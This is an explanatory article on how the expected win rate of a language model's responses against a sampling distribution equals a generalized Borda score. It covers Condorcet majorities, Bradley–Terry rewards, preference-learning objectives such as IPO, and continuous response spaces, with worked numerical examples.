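# Expected win rate against a sampling distribution as a generalized Borda score

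## What are a win rate, a Borda count and a majority ordering?

A win rate is the share of comparisons that a contestant wins. Language model researchers use it to measure the quality of a model's answers. A judge compares each answer with a rival answer to the same question, and the researchers count the wins. If they draw the rival at random from a fixed pool, an answer's expected win rate is the probability that it beats the rival. The Borda count is a much older score from the theory of elections. Each voter ranks all the candidates, and a candidate earns more points for a higher rank. The two scores are the same quantity apart from scale, and either can disagree with a majority vote between two contestants.

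### How judges compare responses

A language model takes a text, called the prompt, and returns another text, called the response. Most prompts have no answer key, so developers collect people's opinions of the responses. The usual reason for asking people to compare responses rather than write down rules is that people can recognise good behaviour much more easily than they can define it (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*).

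In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of assistants that remember facts about their users, participants saw a query from their own chat history with two responses side by side. They picked one of five options, from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". Without the strength of the preference, each judgement consists of a prompt, two responses, and a label for the preferred one. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, point out that the researcher chooses where the prompts and responses come from, but the label depends on who is judging.

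For a fixed prompt, the preference probability P(y≻z) is the probability that a randomly drawn judge prefers response y to response z. A tie counts as half a win for each side, so P(y≻z) + P(z≻y) = 1, and a response compared with itself gets P(y≻y) = 1/2.

A preference probability of 0.6 can arise in different ways. Six judges in ten may firmly prefer y while the other four firmly prefer z, or all ten may be unsure and each choose y six times out of ten. Real data probably mix the two, which cannot be told apart from one label per judge. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) calls disagreement "noise" when it comes from inattention, unclear guidelines or plain error, and "signal" when it comes from the judges' own beliefs and experience.

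Researchers have found both kinds. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* measured the noise in a single judge by asking ten participants to repeat 75 comparisons after three days, with their earlier choices hidden. The participants preferred the same response again in 68.0% of cases. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called one response much better, and 58.6%, not far above the 50% expected by chance, when they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, but *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports a similar problem in two widely used datasets of numerical ratings, where the same annotator sometimes scored two very similar items at least 15 points apart.

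Disagreement between people is at least as easy to find. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) analysed MultiPref, a collection of 10,461 comparisons, each judged by two crowdworkers and two screened experts. The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of the comparisons. On 2,885 comparisons, the crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the experts, but on 9.2% of these the two pairs chose opposite winners. One careless person could not cause such a split, though chance could explain some of them where the responses were close.

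The interpretation of this disagreement is disputed. Halpern and colleagues observe that standard training methods treat conflicting labels as noisy measurements of one underlying truth, though the labels may conflict because people want different things. P(y≻z) is defined as how often y wins, whatever the cause of the disagreement.

### Ten judges and three responses

A small example makes the definitions concrete. Ten judges each rank three responses to one prompt, A, B and C, from best to worst:

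| Judges | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 5 | A, B, C |
| 1 | A, C, B |
| 4 | B, C, A |

There is no noise here. Every judge has a fixed ranking and answers every comparison in line with it, so all the disagreement lies between judges. To find P(A≻B), count the judges who place A above B: the five in the top row and the one in the middle row, six out of ten. The same six place A above C. Nine judges place B above C, everyone except the one in the middle row. Each entry below is the probability that the response at the left of the row beats the response at the head of the column:

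| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| **B** | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| **C** | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

### Policies, win rates and rewards

A language model's response to the same prompt usually varies. The model defines a distribution over responses, which researchers call a policy. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, use the word for any decision rule, random or not, that maps a context (here the prompt) to an action (here the response). The notation π(y) means the probability that policy π returns y.

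The opponents come from a distribution too, the sampling distribution μ. It might be a rival model, an older version of the same model, or a fixed list of responses with a weight on each. Once μ is fixed, every response has an expected win rate against it:

B_μ(y) = Σ_z μ(z) P(y≻z).

The generalized Borda score of a response y, B_μ(y), is the average probability that y beats an opponent, weighted by how often each opponent is drawn from μ. The win rate of a policy π is the average score of its responses, Σ_y π(y) B_μ(y).

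Suppose the opponent in the ten-judge example is B half the time and C half the time. Response A wins with probability 0.6 against either, so its score is 0.6. Response C wins with probability 0.1 against B and 0.5 against itself, so its score is 0.3. A policy that returns A and C equally often has a win rate of 0.45.

Zhang and Ranganath, who call μ the anchor distribution, give a reason to prefer this number to other measures of a model's quality. They require a measure to rise with the probability of winning in a single match-up, and to weight prompts, responses and opponents by how often they occur. They prove that only win rates meet both requirements, if win rates include those that apply a strictly increasing function to the preference probabilities before averaging.

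Many training methods take another route and look for one number per response that accounts for all the comparisons at once. The number is a reward, r(y), and the usual way to connect it with the judges' choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which takes its name from two statisticians who described it in 1952:

P(y≻z) = σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The chance that one response beats another depends only on the gap between their rewards. With no gap, the two win equally often. The response with the higher reward wins 73% of the time when the gap is 1, and 88% when it is 2.

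This is a strong assumption. Under it, the judges' majorities can never form a cycle, and the sizes of some majorities determine the size of another. In an example from Zhang and Ranganath, one response beats a second with probability 0.6, and the second beats a third with probability 0.7. Under the model, the first must then beat the third with probability of about 0.778. For the ten judges, P(A≻B) = 0.6 and P(B≻C) = 0.9, so the model requires P(A≻C) to be about 0.93. The actual value is 0.6, so no choice of three rewards reproduces the judges' matrix.

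Developers can fit rewards to such data all the same. The fitted reward is the one that maximum likelihood selects, meaning the reward under which the recorded choices would have been most probable if the Bradley–Terry model were true. In practice a computer minimises the sum, over all recorded comparisons, of

log(1 + e^(−(r(winner) − r(loser)))).

A comparison adds little to the sum if the winner's reward is far above the loser's, and a lot if it is far below. The procedure doesn't check whether the model holds, so "the reward" can mean either a quantity that generates the judges' choices or just the best fit to them. According to Halpern and colleagues, developers usually then adjust the policy to earn a higher average reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. How the fitted reward ranks responses therefore affects what the finished model tends to write.

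### Borda's points and Condorcet's majorities

Turning conflicting comparisons into one ranking is an old problem. The Borda count is named after Jean-Charles de Borda (1733–1799), a French naval officer, mathematician and member of the Royal Academy of Sciences in Paris. He criticized the ordinary ballot, in which each elector names one candidate and the candidate with the most votes wins. In *On elections by ballot*, Borda imagined 21 electors who give eight votes to A, seven to B and six to C. A wins, even though the 13 who voted for someone else all prefer both B and C to A. He compared B and C to two athletes who wear each other out and then lose to a third, weaker than either.

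His remedy was an "election by order of merit", in which each elector ranks all the candidates. A last place is worth some amount a, the place above it a + b, the next a + 2b, and so on. Borda defended the equal steps by arguing that a ranking alone gives no reason to think the elector rates the middle candidate closer to the top one than to the bottom one. With 1, 2 and 3 points, the 21 ballots in his example give A 37, B 42 and C 47, exactly the reverse of the ordinary result. He also noticed that these totals match, apart from a constant, the votes each candidate would collect if the electors voted on every pair separately, which is the basis of the link between Borda counts and win rates.

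Modern accounts start the scale at zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* gives n − 1 points for first place among n candidates, n − 2 for second, and so on down to 0 for last. *An axiomatic characterization of the Borda mean rule* (Brandl and Peters, 2018) uses a symmetric version. For each rival, a candidate gains a point for every voter who prefers it to that rival and loses a point for every voter who prefers the rival. When voters submit full rankings without ties, all these conventions give the same ranking of candidates.

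The Marquis de Condorcet (1743–1794), the Academy's Permanent Secretary, also wanted electors to rank the candidates, but he used the rankings only to find which candidate in each pair more electors preferred. According to Barnett's *The French Connection*, a history of both men's work on voting, Condorcet announced his book on 14 July 1784. Borda read his own paper to the Academy a week later, apparently to establish priority, and it went into a volume dated 1781 that was then in press. Borda maintained that he had presented the ideas in 1770, though no archival evidence of this has been found. Condorcet's *Essai* followed in 1785. Barnett follows the historian Iain McLean in tracing the theory of voting further back, to two medieval writers on church elections, Ramon Lull and Nicolas of Cusa.

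Condorcet's majority ordering puts y above z when P(y≻z) exceeds 1/2. A response that beats every other response is a Condorcet winner, and one that loses to every other is a Condorcet loser. In Borda's example, C is the Condorcet winner, by 13 votes to 8 against each rival, and A is the Condorcet loser. Borda's method also chooses C as the winner.

A majority ordering may not be a true ordering, because majority preferences can form a cycle. If three judges rank the candidates A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This cycle leaves no Condorcet winner, even though each judge is consistent. Condorcet knew of the problem. In his first case, as translated by Barnett, 60 voters prefer A to B by 33 to 27, B to C by 42 to 18, and C to A by 35 to 25. He proposed discarding the propositions with the smallest majorities, though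 scholars still disagree about exactly how he meant this to work. A Borda count can produce ties but never a cycle, because it gives each candidate a single score and orders the candidates by those scores.

The ten judges produce no cycle. A beats B by six to four and C by six to four, and B beats C by nine to one. The majority ordering is A, B, C, with A as Condorcet winner and C as Condorcet loser. With 2, 1 and 0 points for the three places, the Borda count comes out as follows:

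| Response | First places | Second places | Last places | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 4 | 12 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 1 | 13 |
| C | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Condorcet used a conflict of this sort as an objection to Borda's method. In his example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces, 81 voters prefer A to B by 41 to 40 and A to C by 60 to 21, yet the Borda totals are 101 for A, 109 for B and 33 for C. Only 31 of those voters rank A first, but Barnett adds that Borda's method can pass over even a candidate whom an outright majority ranks first. Six of the ten judges, for example, rank A first, but B still wins the Borda count by 13 points to 12.

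## Why is the expected win rate a Borda score?

The Borda count gives a response one point for every response ranked below it on a judge's ballot. Each point is also a win, because the same judge would choose the higher-ranked response if asked to compare the two. The expected win rate is therefore the response's total points across all judges, divided by the number of judges and the number of opponents, with a small adjustment for comparisons of a response with itself.

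### From points to probabilities

Borda proved the result for three candidates. Suppose a candidate receives f first places, s second places and t third places, worth 3, 2 and 1 points, for a total of 3f + 2s + t. Every elector ranks the candidate, so f + s + t equals the number of electors, E, and the total is 2f + s + E. If the same electors vote on each pair separately, those who rank the candidate first vote for him in both of his contests, those who rank him second vote for him in one, and those who rank him last vote for him in neither. He therefore collects 2f + s votes, E fewer than his points. With Borda's 21 electors, the candidates collect 16, 21 and 26 votes in the separate contests, and Barnett notes that each total is 21 below the candidate's points.

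The same argument works for n judges and m candidates. Write 1ᵢ(y≻z) for the number that is 1 if judge i ranks y above z and 0 if she does not. With 0 points for last place, judge i gives y the sum of 1ᵢ(y≻z) over all the other candidates z. The points per judge are then

(1/n) Σᵢ Σ_{z≠y} 1ᵢ(y≻z) = Σ_{z≠y} (1/n) Σᵢ 1ᵢ(y≻z) = Σ_{z≠y} P(y≻z).

The left-hand side goes through the ballots one at a time and the middle goes through the opponents one at a time, which does not affect the total. The last step holds because the share of judges who rank y above z is the probability that a randomly drawn judge prefers y. To get the win rate against an opponent drawn uniformly from all m candidates, add 1/2 for the comparison of y with itself and divide by m:

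B_μ(y) = (1/m)(1/2 + points per judge).

Both m and the 1/2 are the same for every response, so the win rate ranks the responses exactly as the points do. For the ten judges:

| Response | Points | Points per judge | Average of the matrix row | B_μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 1.2 | (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6)/3 | 0.567 |
| B | 13 | 1.3 | (0.4 + 0.5 + 0.9)/3 | 0.600 |
| C | 5 | 0.5 | (0.4 + 0.1 + 0.5)/3 | 0.333 |

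Some writers leave out the self-comparison and divide by m − 1, as in *Borda Regret Minimization for Generalized Linear Dueling Bandits* (2023). The three scores are then 0.60, 0.65 and 0.25. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, keep the self-comparison and divide by m. Both versions give the same ranking when all opponents have equal weight.

Borda preferred ranked ballots to separate contests because the number of contests grows quickly. A hundred candidates make 4,950 pairs. But because the score is an expected win rate, we can estimate it without holding every contest. We draw an opponent at random from μ, ask one randomly drawn judge to compare it with y, and record 1 if y wins and 0 if it loses. The expected value of that record is B_μ(y), and the average of 1,000 independent records has a standard error of at most 0.016. *Sparse Dueling Bandits* (2015)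 describes a method of this kind called "Borda reduction". In a dueling bandit problem, a learner repeatedly picks two options and sees only which one wins. The reduction turns this into the ordinary bandit problem, in which each option has its own payoff.

### Unequal weights, ties and inconsistent judges

An ordinary Borda count weights every opponent equally. A sampling distribution can give some opponents more weight than others, and Suk and Agarwal (2024), in *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits Under a Weighted Borda Criterion*, call the resulting score a weighted Borda score. If all the weight is on one opponent, the score is the probability of beating that opponent. Suk and Agarwal put all the weight on the Condorcet winner, which lets them study Borda and Condorcet winners within one framework. Under this weighting, the Condorcet winner has the highest score, 1/2, because no response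 beats it more than half the time.

For the ten judges, the leader depends on how often C turns up as the opponent. Response B does 0.1 worse than A when the opponent is A or B, and 0.3 better when the opponent is C. The gap is therefore

B_μ(B) − B_μ(A) = 0.3μ(C) − 0.1(1 − μ(C)) = 0.4μ(C) − 0.1,

and B leads whenever C makes up more than a quarter of the opponents. Under equal weights C makes up a third.

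With equal weights, the result also depends on which responses are on the list. If we add two copies of B to the three responses, and the judges are indifferent between copies, C makes up only a fifth of the opponents and A leads B by 0.58 to 0.56, although the judges' preferences haven't changed. If the three copies of B share a weight of one third, the scores return to their original values. Procaccia and colleagues propose a training method that similarly gives less weight to responses that closely resemble others. In the interview *Will MacAskill on normative uncertainty*, the interviewer raises the Borda rule's sensitivity to how one divides up the options, and describes MacAskill's remedy as a measure over the set of all possible options. Such a measure has the same role as μ.

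The judges can also have unequal weights without changing the formula, because P(y≻z) already depends on how often each judge is drawn. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) use a Borda count of this kind for a person who is unsure which moral theory is right. The theories act as the judges, each weighted by the person's credence in it. In one of their cases, the person presides over a murder trial and can find the defendant guilty, call for a retrial, or find the defendant innocent. She has 35% credence in a theory that ranks the options in that order, 34% in one that ranks them retrial, innocent, guilty, and 31% in one that ranks them innocent, retrial, guilty. The weighted points are 0.70 for guilty, 1.34 for a retrial and 0.96 for innocent. Against a uniformly drawn option, the win rates are 0.40, 0.61 and 0.49.

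The Borda count can also treat a tie as half a win. MacAskill and colleagues score an option by subtracting the number of options ranked above it from the number ranked below it. They do this so that each theory's scores have the same total, with or without ties, because otherwise some theories would have more voting power than others for no good reason. They note that giving half a point for each tie produces an equivalent score.

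The rule for counting draws can matter a great deal in practice. Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, had a language model judge each pair of responses twice, with the order swapped, and recorded a draw unless the two verdicts agreed. In one test, a small model won 13.0% of its comparisons and drew 42.3%, while a version trained on preferences won 14.0% and drew 55.0%. Training therefore raised the win rate by only one percentage point when draws counted for nothing, but raised it from 34.2% to 41.5% when they counted as half-wins.

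Finally, the score can be defined without ranked ballots. The last line of the proof uses only preference probabilities, which exist even when the judges' choices fit no ranking. Suppose every judge prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Ranked ballots could not produce these results, because a judge who ranks X above Y and Y above Z must also rank X above Z. Positional points are therefore undefined, but each response still has a win rate of 1/2 against a uniform opponent. Halpern and colleagues define the Borda score directly in this form, with μ as the distribution from which the comparison candidates are drawn. The definition also works for infinitely many responses, with an integral in place of the sum.

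### The average score is always one half

If the responses themselves come from μ, their average score is 1/2, whatever the judges think. To see why, call the average S and write it out in full:

S = Σ_y Σ_z μ(y) μ(z) P(y≻z).

The names y and z are arbitrary, so S is also the sum of μ(y) μ(z) P(z≻y). Adding the two versions gives 2S as the sum of μ(y) μ(z) [P(y≻z) + P(z≻y)]. The bracketed term is always 1, including for self-comparisons, where P(y≻y) = 1/2. The products μ(y) μ(z) add up to 1, so 2S = 1 and S = 1/2. For example, the ten judges' scores under equal weights, 0.567, 0.600 and 0.333, average 0.5.

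Brandl and Peters use a symmetric score, votes for a candidate minus votes against it, that averages 0 over all candidates, which is the same property in another form. Dividing this score by 2nm and adding 1/2 gives the win rate under equal weights. Response B loses to A by 2 votes and beats C by 8, so its symmetric score is 6 and its win rate is 1/2 + 6/60 = 0.6.

The score is purely relative because its average over the pool is fixed at 1/2. If every response in the pool improves by the same amount, so that no preference probability changes, the scores stay the same. At least one response in the pool must score 1/2 or more, and they cannot all score above 1/2. These limits don't apply to a response outside the pool. For example, when the opponent is B or C with equal probability, B scores 0.7 and C scores 0.3, which average 0.5. A scores 0.6, but its score isn't included in that average.

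*Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) uses this property to bound the distortion of Borda's method, which is the worst-case ratio between the average utility of the best candidate and that of the winner. The proof starts from the facts that the winner's Borda score is at least as high as the best candidate's and, since the scores have a fixed sum, at least average. The resulting bound is β(1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)), where β measures how sharply voters' choices respond to differences in utility. For β = 5, the bound is about 5.07, regardless of the number of candidates.

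### From responses to policies

A policy's win rate, the average score Σ_y π(y) B_μ(y) of its responses, is linear in π. If one policy has a win rate of 0.5 and another 0.6, flipping a fair coin between them gives 0.55. A mixture can never do better than the best policy in it, so always returning a response with the highest Borda score gives the highest possible win rate against a fixed μ. For the ten judges, that response is B, with a win rate of 0.6. In their proofs, Hosseini and colleagues use the fact that, against any fixed opponent, some single response does at least as well as every mixture.

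The win rate is also linear in μ. A response's score against an equal mix of two rival models is the average of its scores against each. Zhang and Ranganath require a measure to weight everything by how often it occurs, and this requirement includes linearity in π, in μ and in the distribution of prompts. The linearity fails if π and μ change together. By the argument above, a policy that plays against itself has a win rate of exactly 1/2, no matter how good it is. Choosing B as the best response also assumes that the opponent's policy is fixed. An opponent who knew that B was coming could switch to A and win 60% of the time. Hosseini and colleagues study that situation as a game in which both sides choose policies.

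They also test a simple use of the score, which they call Borda Best-of-N. For each prompt, the method draws N responses from a language model, uses a preference model to estimate the probability that each one beats each of the others, and returns the response with the highest average. The sampled responses serve as both candidates and opponents, so μ is approximately the language model's own policy. With N = 64, the expected win rate rose from 62.9% to 72.5% on a summarisation dataset, from 44.1% to 67.9% on a dataset of general requests, and from 23.9% to 45.7% on one of instructions. These win rates were measured against reference answers from the datasets instead of the sampled responses, and a different model judged them. The identity does not guarantee an improvement when the opponents and judge change, so the improvement is an empirical finding.

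### The win rate as a training objective

The same average appears in a family of training objectives called ΨPO, which Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, introduced to compare methods of learning from preferences. Write ρ for the distribution of prompts x. The objective is to choose π to maximise

E[Ψ(P(y≻z | x))] − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref),

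where x comes from ρ, y from π and z from μ. Ψ is any function that never decreases. The other term is the usual penalty for drifting from the starting policy, here called the reference policy π_ref. KL measures the distance, and τ sets how much it costs. If Ψ is the identity, so that Ψ(q) = q, and the penalty is dropped, what remains is

Σ_x ρ(x) Σ_y π(y | x) B_μ(y | x).

This is the win rate of π against μ. Azar and colleagues call it the total preference for π over μ and note that ordinary reinforcement learning could maximise it with B_μ(y | x) as the reward.

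The formula computes Borda scores separately for each prompt, using that prompt's own candidates and preference probabilities, and then averages over prompts. It never compares answers to different prompts. For example, a policy that wins 90% of the time on one prompt and 30% on another has an overall win rate of 60% if the two prompts are equally common.

With the penalty in place, the best policy no longer puts everything on one response. For each prompt, Azar and colleagues derive the solution

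π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(B_μ(y)/τ).

With the ten judges, a uniform μ, a reference policy that returns A, B and C equally often, and τ = 0.1, the best policy returns B 56% of the time, A 40% and C 4%, for a win rate of 0.576. The response with the highest Borda score gains the most relative to the reference policy, and a smaller τ brings the policy closer to returning B every time. Azar and colleagues' method, IPO, reaches this solution from judged pairs without estimating the scores.

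They chose the identity because it is bounded. They show that when the Bradley–Terry model holds, standard training corresponds to Ψ(q) = log(q/(1 − q)), which goes to infinity as q approaches 1. If the judges always prefer y to z, this Ψ drives the probability of z to zero, however large the penalty weight τ is. With the identity, and with μ split equally between the two, y scores 0.75 and z scores 0.25. If the reference policy returned both equally often, training with τ = 1 would only raise y to about 62% and lower z to about 38%.

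### Why every response must face the same opponents

All of this assumes a single μ. A raw win fraction, the number of wins divided by the number of comparisons, may violate this assumption. Consider four players, where W and X are equally strong, Y is middling and Z is weak. W and X each beat Y with probability 0.8 and Z with probability 0.9, and Y beats Z with probability 0.8. The organisers mostly pair players of similar strength, so W plays X 40 times, Y plays Z 40 times, and W plays Y 10 times. Suppose each player wins exactly the expected number of games.

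| Player | Wins | Games | Raw win fraction | Score against a uniform opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 28 | 50 | 0.56 | 0.675 |
| X | 20 | 40 | 0.50 | 0.675 |
| Y | 34 | 50 | 0.68 | 0.425 |
| Z | 8 | 40 | 0.20 | 0.225 |

Y ranks first by raw win fraction, even though Y lost eight of ten games against W. Each player's fraction is a valid Borda score, but against that player's own mix of opponents. W met a strong player in four games out of five, while Y met a weak one in four out of five. This imbalance can't be detected from the overall average, which is always one half because every game produces one win and two appearances. Here the four players have 90 wins in 180 appearances. One possible fix is to fit a reward that accounts for the strength of each opponent.

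For language models, the simplest safeguard is to draw both responses in every comparison independently from μ, so that whatever one response is, the other is a draw from μ. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) assume this scheme in *Distortion of AI Alignment* when they define a response's normalized Borda score as the fraction of its comparisons that it wins.

Even here, the treatment of self-comparisons can change the ranking. If the researchers discard pairs in which a response is compared with itself, each response is scored against μ with that response removed, so different responses are scored against different distributions. Suppose μ gives A, B and C weights of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. When self-comparisons count as half-wins, A leads B by 0.59 to 0.57. When they are discarded, B is compared with C two-thirds of the time and with A otherwise, and B leads A by 0.73 to 0.60. B gains because 70%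 of its comparisons had been with itself, and each of those counted as only half a win.

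## What changes when the response space is continuous?

When the responses form a continuum, an integral replaces the sum in the definition of the generalized Borda score, and most of the earlier arguments carry over. Equal weights are an obvious sampling distribution for a short list of candidates, but an infinite set has no such default, so someone has to choose μ before the score is defined. There may also be no response with the highest score.

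Halpern and colleagues call the set of possible responses to a prompt "effectively unbounded" and treat any list of candidates as a sample from it. The set is truly continuous when a response is a quantity or a design setting, or when researchers represent texts as points in space.

### From a sum to an integral

The general definition is

B_μ(y) = ∫ P(y≻z) μ(dz).

If μ has a density f, the expected win rate of y is ∫ P(y≻z) f(z) dz. If μ puts all its weight on a list of responses, the integral is the sum Σ P(y≻z) μ(z) over that list.

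*Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (González, Dai and colleagues, 2017) uses this score to look for the best setting of a system, such as a web page, when people can only say which of two settings they prefer. The paper integrates the preference probability over a bounded region of settings and divides by the region's volume, which makes μ uniform. It calls the result the soft-Copeland score. An ordinary Copeland score counts the opponents that a candidate beats by majority, while the soft version keeps the probabilities instead of rounding them to wins and losses. The integral rarely has an exact formula, so the paper estimates it by averaging the preference probability over randomly chosen "landmark" opponents.

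A distribution on a continuum assigns probabilities only to measurable sets, which include every set likely to come up in practice. For the integral to be defined, the set of opponents that y beats with probability at most c must be measurable for every number c. The integral then lies between 0 and 1, because P does. A policy's win rate also averages B_μ(y) over y, so P must be measurable as a function of the pair (y, z). Fubini's theorem then allows the two averages to be taken in either order, and the proof that the average score over μ is 1/2 still works with integrals in place of sums.

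For texts, the condition holds automatically. A language model builds a text from a finite vocabulary of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so the finite texts can be numbered 1, 2, 3, ..., and every set of them is measurable. However, the model stops only when it produces an end marker, which it might never do. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2022) describes this as probability "leaking" onto infinite sequences. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) calls a model tight if infinite sequences have total probability zero, and proves that a model is tight if its chances of stopping at each step, given that it has not stopped before, add up to infinity. A chance of 1/(n + 1) at step n is enough. With a chance of 1/(n + 1)², the model never stops with probability 1/2. If that model supplied the opponents and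 only wins against finished texts counted, no response could score above 1/2. Du and colleagues prove that many popular families of language models are tight, and in practice a limit on length removes the problem.

Under a continuous μ, the probability of drawing any given response is zero. Each response y still has a score, even if it lies far from anything μ produces, because the formula uses the probability that y beats each opponent, not the probability of drawing y. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) first measures win rates against the model that generated the candidates, then against an arbitrary distribution, giving the example of AlpacaEval, an automated test in which the opponent is a strong model such as GPT-4. To estimate the score of a response that μ never returns, researchers have to include it in comparisons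 deliberately. Comparisons between two draws from μ never include it, so a reward fitted to such data has to extrapolate.

When μ is continuous, any single opponent has probability zero, so the result against it has no effect on the score. This holds even for the Condorcet winner. It also holds for y itself, so the treatment of self-comparisons, which can change the ranking of a short list, no longer matters.

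### Why equal weights are not available

No probability distribution gives the same weight to every finite text. Under the rule of countable additivity, the probabilities of countably many separate outcomes must add up to the probability of them all, which here is 1. The total would be infinite if every text had the same positive probability, and zero if every text had probability zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Infinity* discusses the same problem as a fair lottery on the natural numbers. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti kept the lottery fair by giving up countable additivity and requiring probabilities to add up only over finitely many outcomes.

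Under that solution, the average Borda score would no longer always be 1/2. Suppose the texts are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and every judge prefers the text with the higher number. Each text beats only finitely many others, and a finite set has probability zero in a fair lottery, so every text scores 0, and the average is also 0. The earlier proof fails because it swaps the order of two infinite sums, which isn't always valid without countable additivity.

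Giving equal weight to all texts of up to L tokens and letting L grow doesn't help much. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, 99.998% of these texts have exactly L tokens, and almost all of them are gibberish, so nearly any readable response would score close to 1. For some preferences, the score doesn't converge. If y beats every text with an even number of tokens and loses to every text with an odd number, its score swings between almost 1 and almost 0 as L increases.

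Uniform distributions exist on a bounded continuum, but which distribution is uniform depends on how the responses are measured. Suppose a response is a square with a side of up to one metre. If the side is uniformly distributed, half the squares have a side under 50 centimetres. If the area is uniformly distributed, only a quarter do, because a side of 50 centimetres gives an area of 0.25 square metres. The side z, in metres, then has density 2z. Both distributions are uniform in some measurement, and nothing about squares gives a reason to prefer either.

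Procaccia and colleagues have to make this choice in their method for discounting near-copies. They place the responses in a space and weight each one by the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other response. In their example, responses at the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) of a square have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. They then add a response at (0.9, 1), a near-copy of the one at (1, 1). These two have a combined weight of 0.42, and the weights of the other two fall only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24.

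These weights depend on the coordinates. Responses at 0, 0.5 and 1 on a line have weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, but squaring the coordinates changes the weights to 0.125, 0.5 and 0.375. In one experiment, Procaccia and colleagues used an embedding model to turn descriptions of Paris into vectors, and used a cube in those coordinates as the space. They report similar results for other spaces, which is reassuring for that experiment but doesn't make any of the spaces the natural choice.

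A slightly wrong μ can change a response's score only slightly. No response's score can differ between two opponent distributions by more than their total variation distance, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of opponents. For squares with uniformly distributed sides and squares with uniformly distributed areas, this distance is 0.25. Sriraman and Block use the same bound for changes in the policy instead of the opponent.

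The definition therefore has to include the sampling distribution. A response's Borda score is relative to that distribution, just as a percentile is relative to a population.

### The score as an average percentile

The comparison with percentiles is exact. Suppose a single judge assigns each response a utility u(y) and always prefers the higher one. She then chooses y over z with probability 1, 0 or 1/2, depending on whether u(y) is higher, lower or equal, and the integral becomes

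B_μ(y) = μ(u(z) < u(y)) + ½ μ(u(z) = u(y)).

This is the share of μ that she places below y, with ties counted as half. A score of 0.9 means that she prefers y to 90% of what μ produces. Sriraman and Block prove this equation for an arbitrary reward function and call the right-hand side the "mid-CDF". A cumulative distribution function (CDF) gives the share of draws at or below a value, and the mid-CDF is halfway between that share and the share strictly below.

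With several judges, P(y≻z) is an average over judges, and B_μ(y) averages it again over opponents. Taking the average over opponents first gives

B_μ(y) = E_i[F_i(u_i(y))],

where u_i is the utility of judge i, F_i is the mid-CDF of that utility under μ, and E_i is the average over judges. The score is the response's average percentile. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove this for a uniform distribution on a finite set, and the same argument works for any μ as long as the two averages can be swapped. For the ten judges and a uniform μ, a first place is worth 5/6, a second place 1/2 and a last place 1/6. Response B has four first places, five second places and one last place, which average to 0.6, as before.

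The percentile form shows that the score ignores how strong a judge's preferences are, because any increasing transformation of her utilities leaves her percentiles unchanged. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with the same three preference probabilities as the ten judges. A is worth 10 to 60% of the judges and 0 to the rest, B is worth 3 to 90% and 1 to the rest, and C is worth 2 to everyone. A has the highest average utility (6, against 2.8 for B and 2 for C), but B has the highest Borda score. Lowering A's value from 10 to 4 for the judges who favor it wouldn't change any comparison.

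Whether this is a defect depends on the case. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions assistant whose mostly well-off users would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. The few who need the information would gain a great deal from it, and percentiles understate their gain. They add that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could also be dangerous. Sriraman and Block question whether a true numerical reward exists when people supply only comparisons. But they prove that if it does exist and has no upper limit, a learned reward can agree with it on almost every pair and still lead to responses whose average true reward falls short by an arbitrarily large amount.

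Siththaranjan and colleagues also ran a small experiment on a continuous space, for which the percentile form gives exact scores. The responses are the numbers from 0 to 1. Every judge values a response a below 0.8 at exactly a. From 0.8 upwards, half the judges value it at 2a and the other half at 0. With a uniform μ, the first half of the judges put each response a at percentile a. The others put everything from 0.8 upwards in a tie at the bottom, at percentile 0.1, and every other response at a + 0.2. Averaging the two groups gives

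- B_μ(a) = a + 0.1 for a below 0.8;
- B_μ(a) = a/2 + 0.05 for a of 0.8 or more.

Every response a has an average utility of a, so response 1 has the highest. Its Borda score is only 0.55, the same as that of response 0.45. A reward fitted to simulated comparisons followed the Borda score closely and departed from the average utility.

For a single judge without ties, the percentile of a response drawn from μ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, as *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) shows. In this setting, if we draw n responses, keep the one with the highest reward, and use the same reward to compare it with another draw from the same model, each of the n + 1 draws is equally likely to be the best. The chosen response therefore wins with probability n/(n + 1), or 80% for n = 4. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that this is an upper limit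 when ties are possible. It also shows that a policy's win rate against the reference model depends on the reward only through the percentile, which it calls the calibrated reward.

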